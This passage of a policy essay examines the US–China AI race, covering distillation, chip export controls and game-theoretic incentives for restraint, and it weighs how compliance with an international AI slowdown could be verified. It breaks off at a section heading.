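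The OpenAI founders soon distrusted one another as well. In September 2017, during talks about creating a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI, and reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent such a dictatorship. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. He has since said that it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's.

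In the 2013 race model, adding teams usually increases the risk, even if each team enters with good intentions. Each founder could still argue that another careful competitor would make the world safer.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its non-profit purpose. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), he demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

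Each side accused the other of acting out of self-interest. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had himself proposed a for-profit structure, provided he kept control. Outside the court, OpenAI's lead lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (The Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). The trial also revealed messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, were apparently conspiring against OpenAI, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). In June a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

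This record probably makes AI executives look more hostile than they are, because lawyers choose the most damaging messages. It also leaves out researchers who decided not to build powerful AI, or to leave it to someone else, because they aren't running frontier developers today. The founders' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about human nature in general, but it matters because they are the people who would have to accept a limit.

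Altman and Musk have at least supported restraint in public, even as their companies fight in court. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with Amodei's September 2026 essay, which called for the industry to pace the frontier, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Five days after the essay appeared, a judge ruled on a request by OpenAI in an antitrust case brought by two of Musk's companies. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI non vedrà l'accordo segreto tra X, SpaceXAI e Apple* (2026) reports that the case continues against OpenAI alone, after Apple, the other defendant, settled.

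Altman and Musk gave up almost nothing by endorsing restraint, so their endorsements are weak evidence that either would slow down. But the endorsements do show that personal enemies can support the same limit. They could both obey it without forgiving each other, just as they already submit their disputes to the same courts.

Inherited aggression is the weakest of the three reasons to think agreement is impossible, since the same people can behave so differently under different rules. Personal ambition is a good reason to doubt that founders will stop voluntarily, though it would matter less if a government could compel all of them to stop. Misjudgement is the most serious obstacle to agreement between states. Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure what the other intends, and neither knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes too dangerous.

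## What slowing down would cost the side that does it

Americans who oppose slowing down often argue that Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead. Even people who want pacing accept part of this argument. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's September 2026 essay, which says that US companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. His argument depends on how large the lead is and whether slowing down for a month shortens it by a month.

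### How far behind Chinese developers are

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind the best American ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This isn't strictly a comparison of countries, because some American developers also release open-weight models, as most leading Chinese developers do. An earlier Epoch AI analysis compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

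NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to be four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may be wider for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) said in a CFR interview that a joint US and UK government assessment had placed it about six months behind on cyber tasks.

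These estimates all measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of general ability, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error were 148 to 159 for the Chinese model and 151 to 161 for the American one, so a difference of a month or two means little.

A follower may need much longer to reach the leader's present level than its measured lag suggests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this time the forward-looking gap. The four-month average lag that Epoch found corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A follower improving at that rate would need more than eight months to make up the four-month lag.

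In late 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese AI developers were six to seven months behind American ones. The article suggested that the true gap was about two months longer, because American developers often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It also estimated that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. This second estimate is much less certain, since nobody has seen Chinese AI develop without American AI to follow, but it matters more for predicting what would happen if the Americans slowed down.

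### How followers keep up

The larger estimate is based on compute. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how AI abilities have improved with compute in the past, that should put the US developers about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, recovers about half of the 13 months for China. That is equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

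To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains another model to imitate them. American developers now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Many attempts fail, but an imitator can learn directly from the successful ones, which makes distillation cheap. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek's most powerful model. Matching a frontier model would take far more data.

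Chinese companies seem to be collecting the outputs of American AI models to improve their own. In early 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million exchanges in five months from five Chinese firms, mostly from Alibaba. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, so it has a stake in these figures. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to the architecture.

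ChinaTalk calls the ways a follower benefits from a leader's work "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to avoid the wind. A follower can read about a promising technique in a blog post, or wait until a leader has shown that an efficient method works and skip the failed experiments. It can buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price. It can also steal the leader's secrets or the model itself.

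Chinese developers also train on American chips, even though the United States doesn't let them import the best ones. Smugglers bring in some chips, and in one case they replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Chinese companies use many more by renting foreign data centres. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives holding their training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with a trained model.

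Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only so much and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese researchers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. ChinaTalk responds that these innovations also help American developers, who have the compute to run more experiments. Still, if Chan is right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese AI less than IFP's estimate implies.

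American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to stop distillers copying its programming skill, because customers can see the code it writes and most of the steps it takes.

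### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. The government could limit developers' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. Or developers could keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Under the second, AI capabilities would grow as fast as before inside the companies, so it wouldn't really slow development.

Limits on compute would shorten the American lead by less than one might expect. If American developers gave up half their compute, their advantage over their Chinese rivals would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. On IFP's figures, that would reduce the lead they would have without any copying from 13 months to nine and three-quarters. They would have to give up fifteen-sixteenths of their compute to lose that lead altogether. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under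 such restrictions, but probably not all of it. A permanent cap would be riskier than a single cut, because if China's compute doubled every year while America's stayed the same, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years.

Even a complete halt could shorten the American lead by less than the length of the halt. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13 months behind if they relied on their own work, but copying closes half the gap to the best American model they can use, leaving them six and a half months behind. If American developers stop for six months while Chinese developers continue at their usual pace, China's own work ends up seven months behind, and copying reduces that to three and a half. The six-month halt has therefore shortened the lead by three months.

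If American developers instead keep working but delay each release by six months, the best model China can copy is only seven months ahead of its own work. Copying closes half of that gap, as before, so Chinese models end up three and a half months behind the American models on sale, but nine and a half months behind the ones American companies use internally.

| What American developers do | China's lag behind the best American model on sale | China's lag behind the best American model anywhere |
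|---|---|---|
| **Carry on as now** | 6½ months | 6½ months |
| **Stop for six months** | 3½ months | 3½ months |
| **Release six months later** | 3½ months | 9½ months |

Suppose, as ChinaTalk does in one example, that Chinese developers gain about six months by learning from American models. If American developers then hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it. It expects American developers to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

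The measured gap is therefore a poor guide to how long the United States could stop before China caught up. If American companies prevented all copying, they would start with a lead of 13 months and lose a full month for every month they stopped. With copying, they would start with half that lead and lose half a month for every month they stopped. In both cases China would catch up after 13 months. However, during a long halt Chinese developers might learn more than half of what they could from the American models, and catch up sooner. To get ahead, they would have to rely on their own research. The Hindustan Times article compares them to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but doesn't overtake it.

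### What could make a slowdown cost more

Release delays protect the lead only if the unreleased models stay secret. If Chinese spies stole one, China would gain a model it couldn't otherwise have copied for months, and the longer a model stayed in-house, the more valuable it would be to steal. Even if the models did stay secret, outsiders would see Chinese models only three and a half months behind the American ones on sale, and might conclude that China was catching up when the real gap had grown. Beijing, unable to see what American companies were using internally, might assume the worst about it.

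Chinese chips could also erode the advantage in compute. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but faced major bottlenecks, many of which remain. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, which can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines and doesn't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 per cent of the AI chips made in 2026 by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Chinese chips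 are therefore a stronger argument against a slowdown of several years than against one of six months.

The most serious objection concerns AI that speeds up AI research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that distillation is securing China's gains just as AI nears the point where it can do this. Suppose American developers become able to automate their research but agree not to. A Chinese developer six and a half months behind reaches the same ability that much later, and does automate. If this triples its speed, it catches up in another three and a quarter months, less than ten months after the Americans agreed to hold back. If the Americans had automated and tripled their own speed, they would have been nineteen and a half months of ordinary progress ahead by the time the Chinese developer began to accelerate.

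Automated researchers would need a lot of compute, however, so a Chinese company could run far fewer of them. Some researchers at Chinese companies also suspect that recursive self-improvement will require sophisticated infrastructure that companies dependent on distillation won't have. If they are right, the Chinese developer would speed up much less than the American one. But nobody has measured how much automation would speed up either developer, so the loss from promising to forgo it is harder to estimate than the loss from any other kind of unilateral restraint.

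### The chip controls after November 2026

American policymakers who want a larger lead rely mainly on export controls. Until November 2026 the controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but mostly did not apply to Chinese companies that rented the same chips abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to cover such rentals, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

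A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, US regulators' measure of chip speed. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would take about seven years to complete the 20,000-chip training run described earlier. The rule also covers chips already installed, and some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

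To make smuggling harder, the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. It also tightens the conditions under which chipmakers such as TSMC can manufacture advanced chips for Chinese designers. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of AI models, the lists of numbers that training produces. It did this by repealing a Biden-era regulation that the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce.

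Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. These figures are rough, since ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* had put the overall share at two-fifths only days earlier. By the newer article's estimate, each tenth of the rented compute that the rule actually stops would set back the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore gain the United States five or six months in compute, but probably less in model ability, because Chinese developers could still copy American work.

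It isn't clear that the rule will stop half. When it came out, it didn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might be able to move its work from Malaysia to Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show, so BIS would have to check that a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used the chips for nothing else.

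Better safeguards against distillation may already be slowing Chinese developers. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed the planned November release of its next flagship model partly because of them, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report published as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The new rule could delay the model further. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Chan told VOA that the safeguards would hurt sooner than the loss of compute, because developers use copied data to refine existing models, while they need compute mainly to train new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the safeguards and the loss of compute together could widen the gap to nine months.

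Chinese companies have bought few of the advanced chips they are still allowed to import. The most powerful of these is Nvidia's H200, which Washington approved for sale to China in January 2026. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" but gave no number, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The lack of orders is weak evidence that the companies had no use for the chips, because Beijing had told them to hold off to protect China's own chip industry. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned the applications without acting on them.

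### Whether controls buy time for restraint

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have the "breathing room" to pace themselves. Anthropic makes the same case for export controls in a comparison of two possible futures for 2028. In one, the United States has defended its advantage in compute, an outcome in which Anthropic has a commercial interest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also judged that controls had slowed China substantially, despite repeated delays in enforcing them. RAND thought controls could affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run, which helps explain how Chinese companies can still produce impressive models.

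Controls may also make China more determined to do without American technology. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Cutting off distillation could have a similar effect. In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese technology blog LatePost paraphrased him as saying that imitation might let the company keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leaders. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for now. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares Chinese AI's dependence on American ideas with the Soviet Union's decision to copy American chips, which left the Soviets permanently a step behind. If that comparison is right, the United States might be safer if its rival keeps copying than if it learns to work without copying.

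Beijing's diplomatic response has been milder than it might have been, and the controls didn't stop the two governments from talking, at least in the first few days. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Two days later, the day the rule took effect, Xi Jinping met Trump warmly in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and didn't mention chips.

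Qian's more damaging objection is that nobody has decided how large a lead would be enough. She put the question to people in Washington who wanted stricter controls before any pacing, and none had a clear answer. They could always point to some other Chinese advantage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity doesn't help much without advanced chips to use it. Another advantage is talent, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. If officials respond to a larger lead by worrying about something else, the controls will have slowed China without making the United States more willing to slow down.

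The US government could link controls to restraint more firmly by saying in advance which limits it would accept once its lead reached a given size. Until it does, there is much better evidence that controls slow Chinese developers than that they make American restraint more likely.

### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

How much the side that slows down would lose also depends on what China's government would do with the opportunity. Its published plans show that it wants to lead in AI, but they set no target for building superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set goals for how widely people and businesses use AI, including a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent for AI devices and agents by 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race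 With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China works to catch up in chips and relies on its strength in applying AI.

Beijing's advice to hold off on buying H200s is consistent with this. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would presumably take every good chip it could get. China's government gave priority to its domestic chip industry, which might take many years to catch up. The advice could also have been a bargaining tactic, or Beijing may have been confident that Chinese companies could keep renting better chips abroad.

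Specialists disagree about how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says it is "complete BS" to believe that China would carry on and win if the United States slowed down. Sihao Huang, a researcher, told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese government was very much motivated by "winning" the technology race, and that engineers in Shenzhen were anxious and working hard to catch up. The two views are compatible if Huang's "winning" means a general lead in technology rather than superintelligence.

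China's companies may also be more ambitious than its government. AI Under Heaven reports that the launch of ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that AGI was a good bet. In 2024 he said China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate ideas as well as imitate them. An American slowdown would give people like him a chance to take the lead, and their success might change what Beijing wants.

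ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers how Chinese regulators might react when a Chinese company matches Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities led the White House to start approving frontier models before release. In June a co-founder of Zhipu predicted that a Chinese company would do this before the end of 2026. If Beijing then held the model back for the sake of China's own security, it would be hard to argue that China would never slow down, but letting the company publish it for anyone to download would give Americans who want to keep racing a much stronger case.

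## Can compliance be checked?

An American president deciding whether to slow down AI development would have to guess what Beijing would do with the opportunity. That guess would matter much less if American inspectors could see whether Chinese developers had slowed down too. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each state can tell that the others are complying. If inspections were good enough, two governments that completely distrust each other could still keep a pact, because neither would expect to get away with breaking it.

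### How likely detection has to be

In the first payoff table for states A and B, mutual restraint was worth 60 to each, racing alone 70 and a mutual race 30. Suppose both have promised to hold back, and A considers racing in secret. If B never finds out, A gets 70. If B finds out early enough to race as well, A gets only 30. When the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth

70(1 − d) + 30d = 70 − 40d,

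which is less than 60 once d is more than 25 per cent. Above that figure A keeps the pact out of self-interest, and B can rely on this without knowing anything about A's good faith. In the assurance game, where racing alone was worth only 50, cheating doesn't pay even if nobody is looking, so inspectors would only have to provide reassurance.

The figure of 70 may be too low. It assumes a prize of 100 and a 70 per cent chance that a hurried project would avoid catastrophe, but a state that cheats while its rival holds back doesn't have to hurry. If going slower raises that chance to 90 per cent, undetected cheating is worth 90. In general, if undetected cheating is worth P, the chance of detection must be more than (P − 60)/(P − 30) to deter it.

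| Value of racing undetected | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| **50** | None |
| **70** | 25% |
| **90** | 50% |
| **150** | 75% |
| **300** | 89% |

A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant might put the prize near the bottom of the table. Heavier penalties would reduce the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If getting caught left A with nothing instead of 30, the 25 per cent would fall to 14 and the 50 per cent to 33.

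Inspectors could catch most cheats by combining several methods, even if each method alone would miss most of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent methods. If each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 26 per cent chance. To reach 75 per cent together, each would need a chance of about 21 per cent. These calculations are optimistic because they treat the methods as fully independent, and a government that is good at hiding a project from satellites is probably also good at keeping its staff quiet.

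A violation also has to be discovered in time for others to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the supply of computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly breaks it can reach the level at which everyone stopped, and the less time its rival has to respond. In one example, cooperation can hold for 18.9 months, though that number depends on the example's assumptions. A long pause would probably need steadily better monitoring, or a limit on new chips as well as on training.

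### Finding a large training run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier example, needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time. To finish in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a developer needs about 32,000 chips, which would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices.

They would also use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, this run would draw about 42 megawatts. The paper cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Someone breaking the agreement could use fewer chips for longer, but even a year-long run would need about 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts.

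A stricter limit is much harder to police. A run that just exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would need only about 320 chips for 90 days and draw less than half a megawatt. Inspectors would be very unlikely to spot it from outside, so they would have to know where the chips were.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for checking compliance. Regulators would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how it had produced the snapshots. The aim was to give governments confidence that nobody was breaking the rules on a large scale, without affecting home computers or exposing developers' models and data.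 Later studies have mostly examined how to build such a system and how a hostile government might defeat it.

#### Counting the chips

Chip factories are a good place to start checking compliance, since fewer than 20 of them make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could count the chips there, record each sale and follow the chips to their data centres. They could also track the specialised machines that a secret factory would need. Chips already in use are harder to trace because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Governments would have to rely on owners' declarations, company sales records and intelligence to find them.

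Once owners had declared their chips, inspectors could visit, check a random sample and install cameras to make sure none left the building. They could also compare the electricity a data centre used with what its declared chips should need. Satellites can spot construction and waste heat, but they can't reliably tell AI data centres from other kinds. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because a missing chip is very hard to find again.

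#### Checking what the chips did

A declared data centre could still run a forbidden job. To rule this out, its operator would have to account for its chips' time. The 32,000 chips in the example provide about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. The operator would list every job, and inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs to see whether they got the same results in the time claimed.

If these checks accounted for 95 per cent of the hours, the remaining 5 per cent would be enough for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret work. That is a twentieth of the run in the example, but five times MIRI's limit. An inspection system that is good enough for one treaty may therefore be useless for another.

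#### Asking the people

A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might report it. If 200 people knew about the project and each had a one in 500 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 33 per cent. That would be enough to deter cheating when undetected racing is worth 70. But a government could choose loyal staff and threaten them, and they might all stay silent for the same reason.

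Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they can't say how well they would work. Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies would keep spying, but a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to share its evidence.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to develop many of these methods. The times below are from their November 2024 report:

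| Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|
| **Register of chips, owners and locations** | Under 1 year |
| **Inspection of chip factories** | Under 1 year |
| **Satellite images, informants and interviews** | Under 1 year |
| **Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres** | Under 2 years |
| **Sensors that record chips' power use and data traffic** | 1–3 years |
| **Chips that prove their location by how fast they answer signals** | 2–4 years |
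| **Secure processors that monitor and control AI chips** | 2–5 years |

The slower methods may still be years away, even though two years have passed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so they offer little protection against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

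Adding a device to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought a simple one could take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install. It would be a secure processor in a case that destroyed the chip if anyone opened it, and it would prove only where the chip was. Inspectors would have to find all the existing chips before fitting the device.

Baker and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about the technology. Drawing on 18 interviews with experts, they outlined a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. But they expect cheats to be able to evade the chip-based methods until there is much more research and testing. Their paper hadn't been peer reviewed.

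Registers, cameras and inspectors could be ready soonest, but they require the most access. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often make up for missing technology, but they assume that leaders would be as committed to the agreement as the United States was to fighting terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of verification and enforcement but assesses only their technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which could easily take longer to settle than the engineering. Without inspection, a country's signature is weak evidence that it will comply. The Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons after joining a treaty that banned them.

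### What would make cheating easier to hide

#### Better algorithms

At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, which cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the 32,000-chip project shrinks quickly:

| Years from now | Chips needed for the same ability in 90 days |
|---|---|
| **0** | 32,000 |
| **1** | 10,700 |
| **2** | 3,600 |
| **3** | 1,200 |
| **5** | 130 |

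After three years the project draws about 1.5 megawatts, and after five it fits in a room. The MIRI draft's ban on efficiency research is meant to prevent this, but research is harder to monitor than chips, and finding a more efficient method might take only a few researchers and some small experiments. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to check that permitted training uses only approved methods, which would require developers to let them look closely at their work.

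#### Training in several places

A developer can split a training run across data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. In their example, seven such clusters would be enough, and each would use at most about 7 megawatts.

Spreading the work across cities slows training, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's billions of numbers, and these take longer to send over long distances. Companies usually avoid this delay, but a government that wanted to hide a project might accept it, so today's commercial practice is a poor guide to what someone breaking an agreement could do.

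#### Training that looks like ordinary use

An operator that says its data centre is answering customers' questions might be training a model on the same chips, and the two activities are hard to tell apart from outside. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to fool it.

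False accusations could also cause a treaty to break down, even if everybody was keeping to it. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of legitimate jobs, inspectors who checked 1,000 of them would have to question about 50 innocent operators.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead. Chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still receive questions and send text answers, but it couldn't exchange updates quickly enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to enter the building and keep watch. The limit may work less well against reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of running the model on practice tasks.

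#### Secrets

The access inspectors need to prove compliance may also let them steal secrets. Rerunning a developer's computing job, for example, normally requires its code and data, and perhaps the model itself. In their report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues say an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. They add that a method suitable for road traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets.

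One answer is a small data centre that both sides guard and trust, where inspectors can rerun jobs without taking anything away. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record would be raw evidence of what the chips had done, and somebody would still have to check it.

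Each government would also suspect the other's equipment. A monitoring device could contain a backdoor for spies, and a device that can switch off forbidden work could also switch off legitimate work during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also recommend restricting verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would protect small companies from intrusion but leave out the 320-chip run that MIRI wants to stop.

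Even good inspections would leave some doubt, so suspicion of cheating could end an agreement that nobody had broken. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and racing openly.

### Measuring the pace itself

A limit on compute controls one cause of AI progress. Several proposals from November 2026 are meant to measure progress more directly, or to measure how much of its effort a company puts into making AI more capable.

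#### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki made the company's case for using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity figures track pretraining, the first main stage of training. If a model gives probability p to the fragment of text that actually comes next, its loss on that fragment is −log p. The average of these losses is the model's log-perplexity, which falls as its predictions improve.

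OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model's uncertainty is equal to that of a choice between about 2.7 equally likely fragments of text. A later model at 0.76 (2.1 fragments) began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

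OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a common limit that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

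The decision may be urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. From 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen at about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

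Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a speed limit, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them. It leaves out gains from later training, such as those from teaching models to reason step by step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Measured by perplexity alone, AI would have made hardly any progress in those years. A developer at the limit could also keep improving its model by other means.

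Scores from different companies aren't yet comparable either. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, and other developers train on different data and split text into fragments differently. Even a shared test would work only if an auditor kept the text secret, because a model trained on that text would get an inflated score. Mowshowitz still thinks the figures are useful for tracking one company's progress over time.

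#### How companies divide their compute

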